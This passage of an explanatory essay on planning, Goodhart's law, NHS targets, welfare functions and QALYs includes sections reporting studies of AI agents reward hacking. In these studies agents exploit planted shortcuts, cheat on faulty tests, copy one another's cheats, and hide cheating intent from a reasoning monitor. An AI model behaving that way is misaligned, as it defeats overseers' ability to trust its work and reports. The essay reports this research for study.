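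A defender of the decree could count as a benefit the lives of the people born because of it, many of whom are surely glad to be alive. The government did little to make those lives good. In 1985 the family incentives came to about 3.61 lei per child per day, enough for 43 grams of preserved milk, according to Country Studies. Families faced food rationing and a shortage of nappies, and their apartments often had no heating.

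### What voluntary measures achieve

Most governments that want more births now try to make having children easier or more attractive, through measures such as China's child payments and Tokyo's matchmaking service. *Causal analysis of policy effects on fertility* (Hart, Bergsvik and colleagues, 2023) reviewed experiments and natural experiments in countries with low birth rates. It found that more childcare raises the number of children people have over their lives, and that financial incentives raise births in both the short and long run.

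The effects are usually small. Spain introduced a payment of €2,500 per birth in 2007 and abolished it a few years later. The economists Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová estimated that births rose by about 3 percent when the payment began and fell by about 6 percent when it ended. Spain's fertility rate was then about 1.4 children per woman, so a 3 percent rise added about 0.04, while reaching replacement level would have taken a 50 percent rise. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026), an economics blog, quotes Geruso and Spears' conclusion that no policy has brought a low birth rate back to replacement level for good.

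Some of these gains may also reflect the timing of births. Marginal Revolution suggests this for Hungary, where births rose with generous subsidies and have since fallen. Stone is more hopeful about Romania, which now pays larger family subsidies than the average among its neighbours. Lifetime births there have caught up with the neighbours' average and begun to pass it, though Romania also differs from those countries in other ways.

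## Why does pushing on a measured outcome damage the unmeasured ones?

India's sterilization totals and Romania's annual birth rate both rose steeply under policies that harmed many of the people counted. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

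*Regressional* failure comes from noise. A score reflects partly what the planner wants and partly luck or error, so picking the highest scorers also favors the lucky ones. A health ministry that copies the district with the fewest infant deaths this year may be copying one that was just lucky. If luck varies as much as real quality does, a district that scores 10 points above average is really only 5 points better on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest failure to correct, since a planner who knows how noisy a measure is can discount the scores accordingly.

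Noise of this kind shrinks the gains without reversing them, as long as very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are more common than extreme successes, a higher score can go with a worse result among the top scorers. For example, if one clerk in a thousand adds a zero to a vaccination count, the top-ranked clinic is probably there because of that error.

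*Extremal* failure happens when a proxy tracks the goal within the observed range but not beyond it. Longer gaps between births are healthier for mothers and babies, but a compulsory ten-year gap would prevent many women from having a second child without improving their health.

In *causal* failure, the planner changes the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Districts where most women give birth in clinics may have fewer maternal deaths because they are richer, so forcing women in other districts to give birth in understaffed clinics may not save any lives.

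*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own aims who respond to the measure. In one Indian district, family planning workers with targets to meet brought in many men over 50 for vasectomies and recorded them as younger.

### A clinic with ten units of effort

Even with perfect records and honest staff, a target can do harm by drawing effort away from work it doesn't measure. Suppose a clinic has ten units of effort to divide between vaccination, whose coverage the ministry measures, and care that nobody records, such as answering a worried parent's questions. If m units go to vaccination and c to unrecorded care, the true benefit is √m + √c, so the first unit spent on either does more good than the tenth.

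| Coverage, m (measured) | Care, c (unmeasured) | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The ministry sees its measure rise in every row. At first the patients gain too, because the clinic had been neglecting vaccination. Moving a small amount of effort from care (c) to coverage (m) changes the benefit by 1/(2√m) − 1/(2√c) per unit, which is positive while m is smaller than c and negative once m is larger. The last unit moved does the most damage, because it adds only 0.16 to the benefit through extra coverage and subtracts 1.00 through lost care.

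An evaluation's findings therefore depend heavily on its timing. Someone who studied the clinic as it moved from 2 to 5 would conclude that the target worked and might recommend a higher one.

### When an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues that objective as far as it can.

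If this process settles down, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise something in its objective, so the process would not have settled.

Their main theorem assumes that the objective never changes, that the robot optimizes it completely, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under these assumptions, the person will end up at or below any given level of wellbeing, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the clinic, care cannot fall below zero, so the benefit stops falling at 3.16. It could fall much further if neglect could turn into abuse.

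Real policy breaks most of these assumptions:

- **The objective can change.** The smallpox campaign switched from counting vaccinations to counting cases.
- **Optimization is rarely complete.** Rural resistance made China relax its one-child limit in 1984.
- **Laws and professional standards can set a floor.** If the clinic had to keep at least 4 units for care, the hardest push would end at (6, 4), where the benefit is 4.45, almost the maximum.
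- **Some good things come together.** A vaccination visit is also a chance to notice a sick child.

These are good reasons to expect less damage than the theorem's worst case. But all except the last depend on somebody being able to resist, enforce a rule or change the target. Similarly, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person can keep gaining by regularly replacing the objective with whatever matters most at the time, provided the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the person can react.

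### Waiting times in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) shows what tough targets can achieve in a democracy, and how staff get around them. From 2001, the government published a star rating for each NHS trust, the local body that runs hospitals or ambulances. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target. A few counted most, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) described the system as "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production quotas.

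The reported gains were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. In 1999–2000, some ambulance trusts reached only 40 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Three years later, even the worst reached nearly 70 percent.

By March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Of the four, only England used star ratings. Wales is a useful comparison because, according to *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009), it had similar policies, hospital organization and resources to England's before 2001, and the main difference afterwards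 was what happened to hospitals that failed.

Some of the reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and a graph of the times showed a suspicious spike at eight minutes. Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Some moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds.

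The targets also harmed patients they did not cover. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, though the true number was probably higher.

In 2004–05, hospitals reported dealing with 96 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had been dealt with in that time. Much of the data came from the organizations being assessed, and no one systematically audited it. Bevan and Hood therefore concluded that they could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

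Later research suggests that a good part of it was. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) used Scotland as a control group. OHE (2016), a British health economics research group, summarizes the result as a fall of 6 or 7 percentage points in the share of English patients waiting more than six months. A follow-up study found that quality of care had not suffered, as measured by deaths and readmissions, but neither measure would count a patient who went blind. *The Asymmetric Effects of Waiting Time Targets in Health Care* (Dimakou, Dimakou and Basso, 2015) found that some hospitals treated all their patients faster, while others traded off patients with short waits against those with long ones.

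The NHS had had long waits for forty years, so it probably started near the top row of the clinic table, where pushing on the measure helps. The government kept pushing, and cut the maximum wait for planned hospital care from 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. The success of the early cuts does not show that the last one was worth what it displaced.

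### Over-optimization in AI

Chatbot developers face the same problem, and they can vary the pressure on the proxy in a controlled experiment. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict these choices. They then adjust the chatbot to score well on the reward model, which is a proxy for what people want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully what happens when this adjustment goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. In one method, the chatbot wrote n answers to each question and the researchers kept the one that the small model scored highest. As n grew, the large model's score for the chosen answers rose at first and then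 fell. The curve was

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in the large model's score, d measures how far the answers have moved from the chatbot's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the small model. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β. At twice that distance it is zero, although the small model's score has kept rising.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimization even in methods that train a chatbot without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not eliminate it.

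*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on prediction tasks with a planted shortcut. In one task, the same sources appeared in both the practice data and the public test, so an agent could look up a source's past results instead of learning to predict them. This raised the public score but was useless on a hidden test with new sources.

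The agents could have ignored the shortcuts, yet AI judges classified 57 percent of the runs as reward hacking. Telling the agents not to rely on them lowered the rate only from 60 to 54 percent, and most of that reduction came from one model, GPT-5.4. In most of the reward-hacking runs, the agent had identified the problem, for example by naming the shortcut. These models are several months old, and the rate varied greatly between tasks, so 57 percent is not a general rate of reward hacking.

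### How cheating spreads

Bevan and Hood worried that honest managers would start gaming targets once they learned that honesty put them at a disadvantage. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a similar process in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

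Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

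Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped more, holding cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when the honest agents stayed silent.

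Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results do not show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use. Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But an agent that behaves well when tested alone may behave differently in a team, which matters if a ministry uses many agents that read each other's work.

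### Would more measures or a better proxy solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to measure what the target left out, and in the clinic example this works well even when the new measure is crude. Suppose the ministry starts measuring care but gives it half its true weight, so that the clinic maximizes √m + 0.5√c. The clinic then does best by putting 8 units into coverage and 2 into care. The benefit is 4.24, compared with 3.16 when care was not measured, so even a badly weighted measure recovers about four-fifths of the benefit lost by ignoring care.

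The calculation assumes that care is the only thing missing and that staff cannot fake the new measure. England's star ratings used about 50 kinds of target, yet researchers found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent serious distortion when important parts of the job remain unmeasured.

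A new measure can also stop working once it becomes part of the target. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading an AI agent's written reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and optimized strongly for it, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

Replacing the proxy with a more accurate one helps too, especially when the old one was poor. A hospital that ranks patients by their past health costs, for example, will miss people who were ill but could not get care. But the returns may diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much a chatbot can improve by learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. The achievable gain is roughly proportional to

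√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the chatbot may move from its original behaviour. If M is the bottleneck, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again judged by a large model instead of people, and the best achievable scores followed the formula closely. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest model, which would imply a million comparisons rather than a trillion. Either way, the safe amount of pressure on the proxy grows much more slowly than the data. The theory assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance, so asking people about the cases where the proxy is most doubtful might work better.

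Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about highly capable AI systems. They consider a system that judges its actions only by their outcomes, according to a fixed objective. Describing one safe outcome in enough detail might take terabytes, and that outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer would have to specify perhaps millions or billions of fallbacks. They prove that, under their assumptions, an objective with too little information about what people want leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. A weaker system with the same objective can still do some good, much as the clinic gains from a modest push on coverage.

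In their proof, Marklund and colleagues assume that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others. They also consider groups of similar outcomes that share the same value, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. Human preferences have much more structure. Someone who objects to police rounding up men for vasectomies will probably object to police rounding up women for compulsory pregnancy checks, and an AI system trained on human writing could learn the connection without a separate instruction for each case. A safe objective could therefore need far less information than they suggest, though nobody knows how much less.

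## Can human welfare be written down as one objective?

Even with a perfect measure of each person's wellbeing, a planner would need a *social welfare function*, a rule that uses everyone's wellbeing to rank outcomes. The *utilitarian* rule adds up everyone's welfare. The *prioritarian* rule also adds up welfare but gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, for example by adding the square roots of everyone's scores. *Maximin*, which economists derive from the philosopher John Rawls, ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person.

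Suppose a planner can fund one of three health plans for Ana, Ben and Cleo.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Sum of square roots | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 64 | 25 | 1 | 90 | 14 | 1 |
| Plan 2 | 49 | 25 | 9 | 83 | 15 | 9 |
| Plan 3 | 25 | 16 | 16 | 57 | 13 | 16 |

Each rule picks a different plan. Moving from Plan 1 to Plan 2, Ana loses 15 points and Cleo gains only 8, so the sum falls. In square roots, Ana loses 1 and Cleo gains 2, so the sum of square roots rises. Moving from Plan 2 to Plan 3, Cleo gains another 7 points, but Ana loses 24 and Ben loses 9. Plan 3 would still win under maximin if those losses were larger, as long as everyone stayed above 9.

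The prioritarian rule also does not specify how much extra weight to give the worse off. A square root is a power of 0.5. With a power of 0.8 instead, Plan 1 scores higher again. The planner could not work out which power to use by measuring Ana, Ben and Cleo more accurately.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The table assumes that the planner can compare one person's welfare with another's. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning, and in 1951 asked what a planner could do with nothing but each person's ranking of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the five conditions that Arrow wanted a method to meet:

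- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It ranks all the options, without going round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, it puts x above y.
- Its ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third option.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all five conditions when there are at least two people and three options. Majority voting, for instance, can produce circular preferences. Suppose a third of voters rank hospitals first, then schools, then roads; a third rank schools first, then roads, then hospitals; and a third rank roads first, then hospitals, then schools. Then two-thirds prefer hospitals to schools, two-thirds prefer schools to roads, and two-thirds prefer roads to hospitals.

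The theorem covers only methods that start from rankings, so *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) goes too far in concluding from it that no coherent definition of society's best interest is also fair and non-dictatorial. If one person would slightly prefer a new park and another needs the same money for dialysis, their rankings show one preference each way but not how much each person has at stake.

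A planner who can compare the two people's gains can use the sum, and one who can tell which person is worse off can use maximin. Both rules meet all five conditions when those conditions are restated for welfare scores. The prioritarian rule needs more information, including a meaningful zero point. If the planner adds 100 to every score in the table, the square roots favour Plan 1, even though the gaps between people are unchanged.

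Comparing welfare between people is also hard. If welfare means getting what you want, a planner trying to keep people equally well off might spend far more on someone who is content only with caviar than on someone who is content with cheap food. People who have learned to expect little would also seem to need little. It is easier to compare people's resources, or what they are able to do, but the planner then has to decide which of these matter in a life.

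AI developers also combine conflicting preferences when they train chatbots on people's choices between answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, given enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the usual method amounts to an old voting rule, the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

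Suppose 55 people rank three answers P, Q, R, and 45 rank them Q, R, P. If everyone compares every pair, P wins 110 of its 200 comparisons, Q wins 145 and R wins 45. Q comes first, although most people prefer P to Q. If the developer removes R, which everyone thinks is worse than Q, P wins by 55 to 45. Ranking answers by their number of wins therefore breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third.

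Halpern and colleagues note that many developers treat disagreement as noise and first replace each split judgement with the majority's answer. P then wins even with R present, because a majority prefers it to each rival. This step looks like routine data cleaning, but it changes which answer the chatbot learns to prefer.

### Private choices and unanimous preferences

Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, found a conflict between personal freedom and unanimous preferences that better measurement does not remove. Sen started from the idea that some choices, such as whether to sleep on your back or your belly, are nobody else's business. He asked only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options. No method of combining preferences can guarantee even this, respect unanimous preferences, and avoid cycles (such as ranking A above B, B above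 C, and C above A) for every set of preferences people might have.

In Sen's example, two men called Lewd and Prude have to decide which of them, if either, will read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, and he wants to read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Prude should likewise decide whether he reads it himself, and he would rather not, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the ranking is circular. A planner who adds up welfare avoids this problem, but will override a private choice whenever other people mind it enough.

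One reply to Sen is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. Another is that he described rights wrongly, because a right to choose your own reading gives you control over what you do and does not rank whole states of society. On this view, a right works more like a constraint than part of the objective.

This problem is serious in birth policy, because relatives, neighbours and ministries often have strong views on how many children a couple should have. A planner could leave those views out of the sum, but some of the people who hold them have a stake in the birth rate themselves, such as workers whose pensions will depend on the next generation's taxes.

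### When the policy changes who exists

Ana, Ben and Cleo exist under all three plans, but a birth policy changes how many people exist and which ones. If a baby bonus leads a couple to conceive a year earlier, they have a different child than they otherwise would have. A rule that nobody may end up worse off then gives little guidance, because someone who is never born cannot be worse off.

Consider three possible populations in which everyone has the same welfare.

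| | People | Welfare each | Total | Average | Total above a critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 800 |
| B | 180 | 6 | 1,080 | 6 | 720 |
| C | 60 | 12 | 720 | 12 | 600 |

B has the highest total welfare and C has the highest average. The last column uses *critical-level utilitarianism*, which subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding, so an extra life counts as an improvement only if its welfare is above that level. A comes first with a critical level of 2, but B would come first with any level below 1 and C would come first with any level above 7.

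The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that maximizing total welfare can favour an enormous population with lives barely worth living. For example, 100,001 people at a welfare of 0.01 have a slightly higher total than the 100 people in A. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*.

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. They argue that a life barely worth living is still worth living, and that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers. In a joint statement published in 2021, 29 philosophers and economists argued that a theory of population ethics can be acceptable even if it leads to this conclusion.

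Maximizing the average avoids it, but can favor adding a person in misery over adding people with good lives, which philosophers call the *sadistic conclusion*. Adding one person at −10 to population A lowers the average to 9.80, while adding ten people at 6 lowers it to 9.64. Critical levels can have the same effect. With a level of 2, one person at −10 subtracts 12 from the total, while twenty people at 1, whose lives are worth living, subtract 20.

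With a higher critical level, the huge population that the rule can favour is less miserable, but the rule also counts a larger number of decent lives as losses. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) calls a high level a "double-edged sword". It proves that no ranking can avoid strong versions of both conclusions while meeting three further conditions, including a minimal concern for equality.

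The strong version of avoiding the sadistic conclusion amounts to requiring that the welfare of unaffected people not affect the ranking. This is plausible because, without it, whether a couple in Moscow should have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

Another response is to care about making people happy but treat creating happy people as neither good nor bad. This fits the common view that nobody has a duty to have children. But suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 3 or, by waiting, a different child with a welfare of 8. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, the two choices are equally good, and the couple has no reason to wait.

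Planners have sometimes had to choose among these views. Like Song's team, Arthur and McNicoll (1972) used control theory in *Optimal Population Policy*, but they tried to maximize welfare rather than reach a chosen population size. They recognized that the best policy depends on whether it should serve people now alive, future generations, possible immigrants or "unborn people". In a footnote, they acknowledge Arrow and Sen, then explain that their method takes a welfare criterion as given and does not require it to represent society.

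Arthur and McNicoll's example measures average welfare by consumption, crowding, the state of the environment and how far couples fall short of the family size they want. They asked their colleagues how much each factor should count. They also discounted future welfare by 3 percent a year, so that welfare a century ahead counted for about a twentieth as much as welfare now. Unlike Song's equations, theirs included a penalty when couples had fewer children than they wanted, but no constraint to prevent it.

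### Quality-adjusted life years

Health services have to ration treatment even though these questions remain open. Many use a narrower objective, the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which weights each year of life by the person's health, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead.

To set the fractions, researchers describe a state of health in terms such as mobility and pain. They then ask members of the public how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. An average answer of seven gives a fraction of 0.7. A drug that adds four years of life in that state produces 2.8 QALYs. If it costs £56,000 more than the existing treatment, each added QALY costs £20,000. For many years NICE, the agency that decides which treatments England's NHS should fund, usually set its limit between £20,000 and £30,000 per QALY.

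QALYs let an agency compare a hip replacement, which makes life better, with a cancer drug that makes it longer. A QALY counts the same for a rich patient as for a poor one. The agency can also use QALYs to measure what else the money could have done. If a health service buys a drug at £100,000 per QALY when other treatments cost £25,000, it gives up four QALYs for each one it gains. The patients who lose out rarely know it, so they cannot campaign as the drug's supporters can.

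The philosopher John Harris argued in the 1980s that QALYs put disabled people in "double jeopardy", because they suffer first from the disability and then from a lower priority for treatment. Suppose treatment would give each of two people ten more years, and one has a disability that gives each year a weight of 0.6. Treating that person produces 6 QALYs, while treating the other produces 10.

Defenders reply that agencies use QALYs to compare treatments, not to tell doctors which patient to save. They add that disabled people often have more to gain from treatments that improve quality of life. This answers Harris's case well, but not the case of a drug that keeps people alive with a disabling disease. At £30,000 per QALY, an agency would pay up to £30,000 for each extra year in full health, but only £18,000 for a year with a quality weight of 0.6.

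Changing the weights does not solve this. People with a disability often rate their lives higher than the public does, so an agency could reasonably raise the weight from 0.6 to 0.9. Extending their lives would then count for almost as much as extending anyone else's, but curing the disability would count for 0.1 QALYs a year instead of 0.4.

Since 2022, NICE has multiplied the QALYs from treatments for the most severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, which offsets some of the disadvantage. The United States went further in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover.

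### Should a powerful AI have one welfare objective?

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley (2018) argues that the impossibility theorems are a practical reason not to give a single fixed objective to an AI system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives. Arrow's theorem is not the strongest support for this, since an AI system might have more information about people's welfare than the theorem assumes. But the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of populations can meet several conditions that most people find hard to give up, including avoiding versions of the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. Any complete formula therefore violates at least one of these conditions, and a system that strictly follows the formula will act on the resulting rankings. Eckersley makes the same argument about rigidly rule-based bureaucracies.

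As an alternative, Eckersley explores an objective that includes uncertainty, for example by leaving some outcomes unranked. A policy that would produce 50 people at a welfare of 5 ranks below A, B and C under the total, average and critical-level rules. A system could reject that policy and leave the choice among A, B and C to people.

Another way is to assign probabilities to several complete rankings. Eckersley proves that the impossibility theorems then set a minimum level of uncertainty. The Lewd and Prude example shows roughly how this works. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the three judgements in the circle, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1. The system must therefore give at least one judgement a chance of at least one in three of being wrong.

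An uncertain system still needs a way to decide how to act. *Accounting for Context* (2026) studies systems that weight ethical theories differently depending on the situation. It proves that some ways of combining the theories can lead a system to choose one option even though every theory ranks another higher. This can happen when the system judges the worse option mainly by a generous theory and the better option mainly by a strict one.

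The main objection to Eckersley's argument is that every policy trades some goods against others, whether or not anyone writes down a formula. If a government spends £2 million per life saved on safer roads but refuses a hospital programme that would save lives at £500,000 each, it has put a value on both sets of lives, and could save more people for the same money. For a similar reason, Rosenfeld and Xu want planners to state their welfare weights openly. Critics could make such precise challenges to QALYs because health agencies had published the numbers.

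Designers also do not have to use the simple sum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a method for building other social objectives into AI systems and illustrates it with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

Trade-offs are unavoidable, and a written formula is often better than a hidden one, but that doesn't mean one formula should settle every trade-off. NICE applies QALYs within a health budget that others set, and has changed its weights after criticism. Within those limits, the calculation rarely gives absurd results. Under most social welfare functions, governments should prevent cholera and vaccinate children. The functions differ far more on how many people should exist, which an AI system in charge of birth policy would have to decide.

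Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose giving up the search for one objective that combines everyone's preferences. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, with the people affected negotiating those standards. A system that advises fertility patients, for instance, would follow the standards of a good medical adviser, even if the ministry wanted more births. This would protect patients better than a fertility target. But those standards would not determine how the ministry should divide its money between fertility treatment and nurseries, and the people affected might not agree on that.

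## Can more data and computing supply what planners lacked?

A planner who has settled on an objective still has to work out how to reach it. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central authority could do this for a whole economy, which is harder than running a vaccination campaign or a birth policy. In that debate they have distinguished the different things a planner can lack, some of which AI supplies much better than others.

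### The economic calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that a socialist government could decide what it wanted people to consume, and could see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. But it would have trouble with choices such as whether to use a river for electricity or extend a coal mine. Each option uses different machines, materials and labour, which come from long chains of production. In a market economy, an engineer can add up the costs in money because owners buy and sell these inputs. A state that owned them all would have nobody to trade with, so it would have no prices and no common unit for comparing the two plans.

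Mises also pointed out that prices omit some things people value. If a waterworks spoils a waterfall, its accounts can include the loss of tourist business but not the loss of beauty. Mises counted health and happiness among the things prices omit, and he ridiculed attempts to put a money value on the people lost in wars. Most of the aims of population programmes are also missing from prices, so a ministry could not use a market to decide how many births to aim for.

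The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. Suppose the board sets the price of coal at 10, and factories want 120 tons while mines offer only 80. The board raises the price to 12. Factories now want 100 tons and mines offer 100, so the board keeps that price. In 1967, Lange thought computers had made finding prices even easier, because a machine could solve all the equations in less than a second. He conceded that some problems would be too large for any computer, and he expected socialist countries to keep using markets for consumer goods.

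The equations still need numbers, and Friedrich Hayek had argued that no planner could obtain them. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) describes knowledge that is scattered among millions of people and soon out of date, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels will sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central planner, because they combine things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter. Prices let people benefit from such knowledge without collecting it. If a source of tin fails, the price rises and users everywhere use less, though few know why.

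Some of the knowledge planners lacked does not exist until people act. In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek argued that people's skills often lie in noticing opportunities, which they could not report to a government agency in advance. A baker finds out whether people on a street want rye bread by trying to sell some, and if a planner forbids the attempt, that data is never created.

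### Could a computer solve the equations?

Computing once looked like the main obstacle to central planning. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* repeats a Soviet economist's estimate that the world's entire population would need millions of years to solve the equations for Ukraine's plan alone.

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, made a more careful estimate of the computing time that planning would take. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Good software in 2012 could find the best plan for that many quantities in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners also have to decide where each product goes. With 1,000 locations, they would have to set 12 billion quantities.

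For the best methods then known, the number of steps was proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error the planner will accept. If n and m both grow a thousandfold, the work grows by 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion. One second becomes roughly a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer barely helps, because ε appears only inside a logarithm.

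This limit has already loosened. In 2019 the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that the computation need only grow as about n^2.37. With Shalizi's other assumptions unchanged, that cuts the computing time from a thousand years to five months. Their method is not yet practical at that size, and real factories have fixed costs, which the formula leaves out and which make the problem much harder. Still, computing is the obstacle technology is most likely to remove.

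A lack of computing power was rarely the main obstacle. China's leaders could have calculated a fairer division of the 1959 harvest by hand. Song Jian's team had enough computing power to project the population for a century, but its equations left out how couples would respond to birth limits.

### How much local knowledge can AI collect?

The best case for optimism is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's (2025) argument, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, that AI can turn much of what only local people knew into information a headquarters can store, copy and use.

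They ask who should control the branches of a café chain. A manager who learns what the neighbourhood likes has knowledge that headquarters lacks. If headquarters owns the café, the manager has less reason to learn, because that knowledge would earn nothing if the two fell out. So while the knowledge stays in the manager's head, local ownership works better. Once software can learn the same things from sales records, headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the ovens. Central control is then sure to be better in their model if

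λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number that headquarters can track. λ is how many times as valuable people's efforts become when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of the value of a manager's effort that would remain without headquarters. With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, coordination must make effort 2.4 times as valuable if headquarters can track only 50 cafés, but only 1.2 times as valuable if AI lets it track all 100.

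In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give away samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and headquarters staff decided what each store would stock. These examples show that people in a distant office can sometimes know a shop's customers better than its manager does. But a cookie company can judge its decisions by profit, and its customers can buy their cookies elsewhere more easily than citizens can leave a birth policy.

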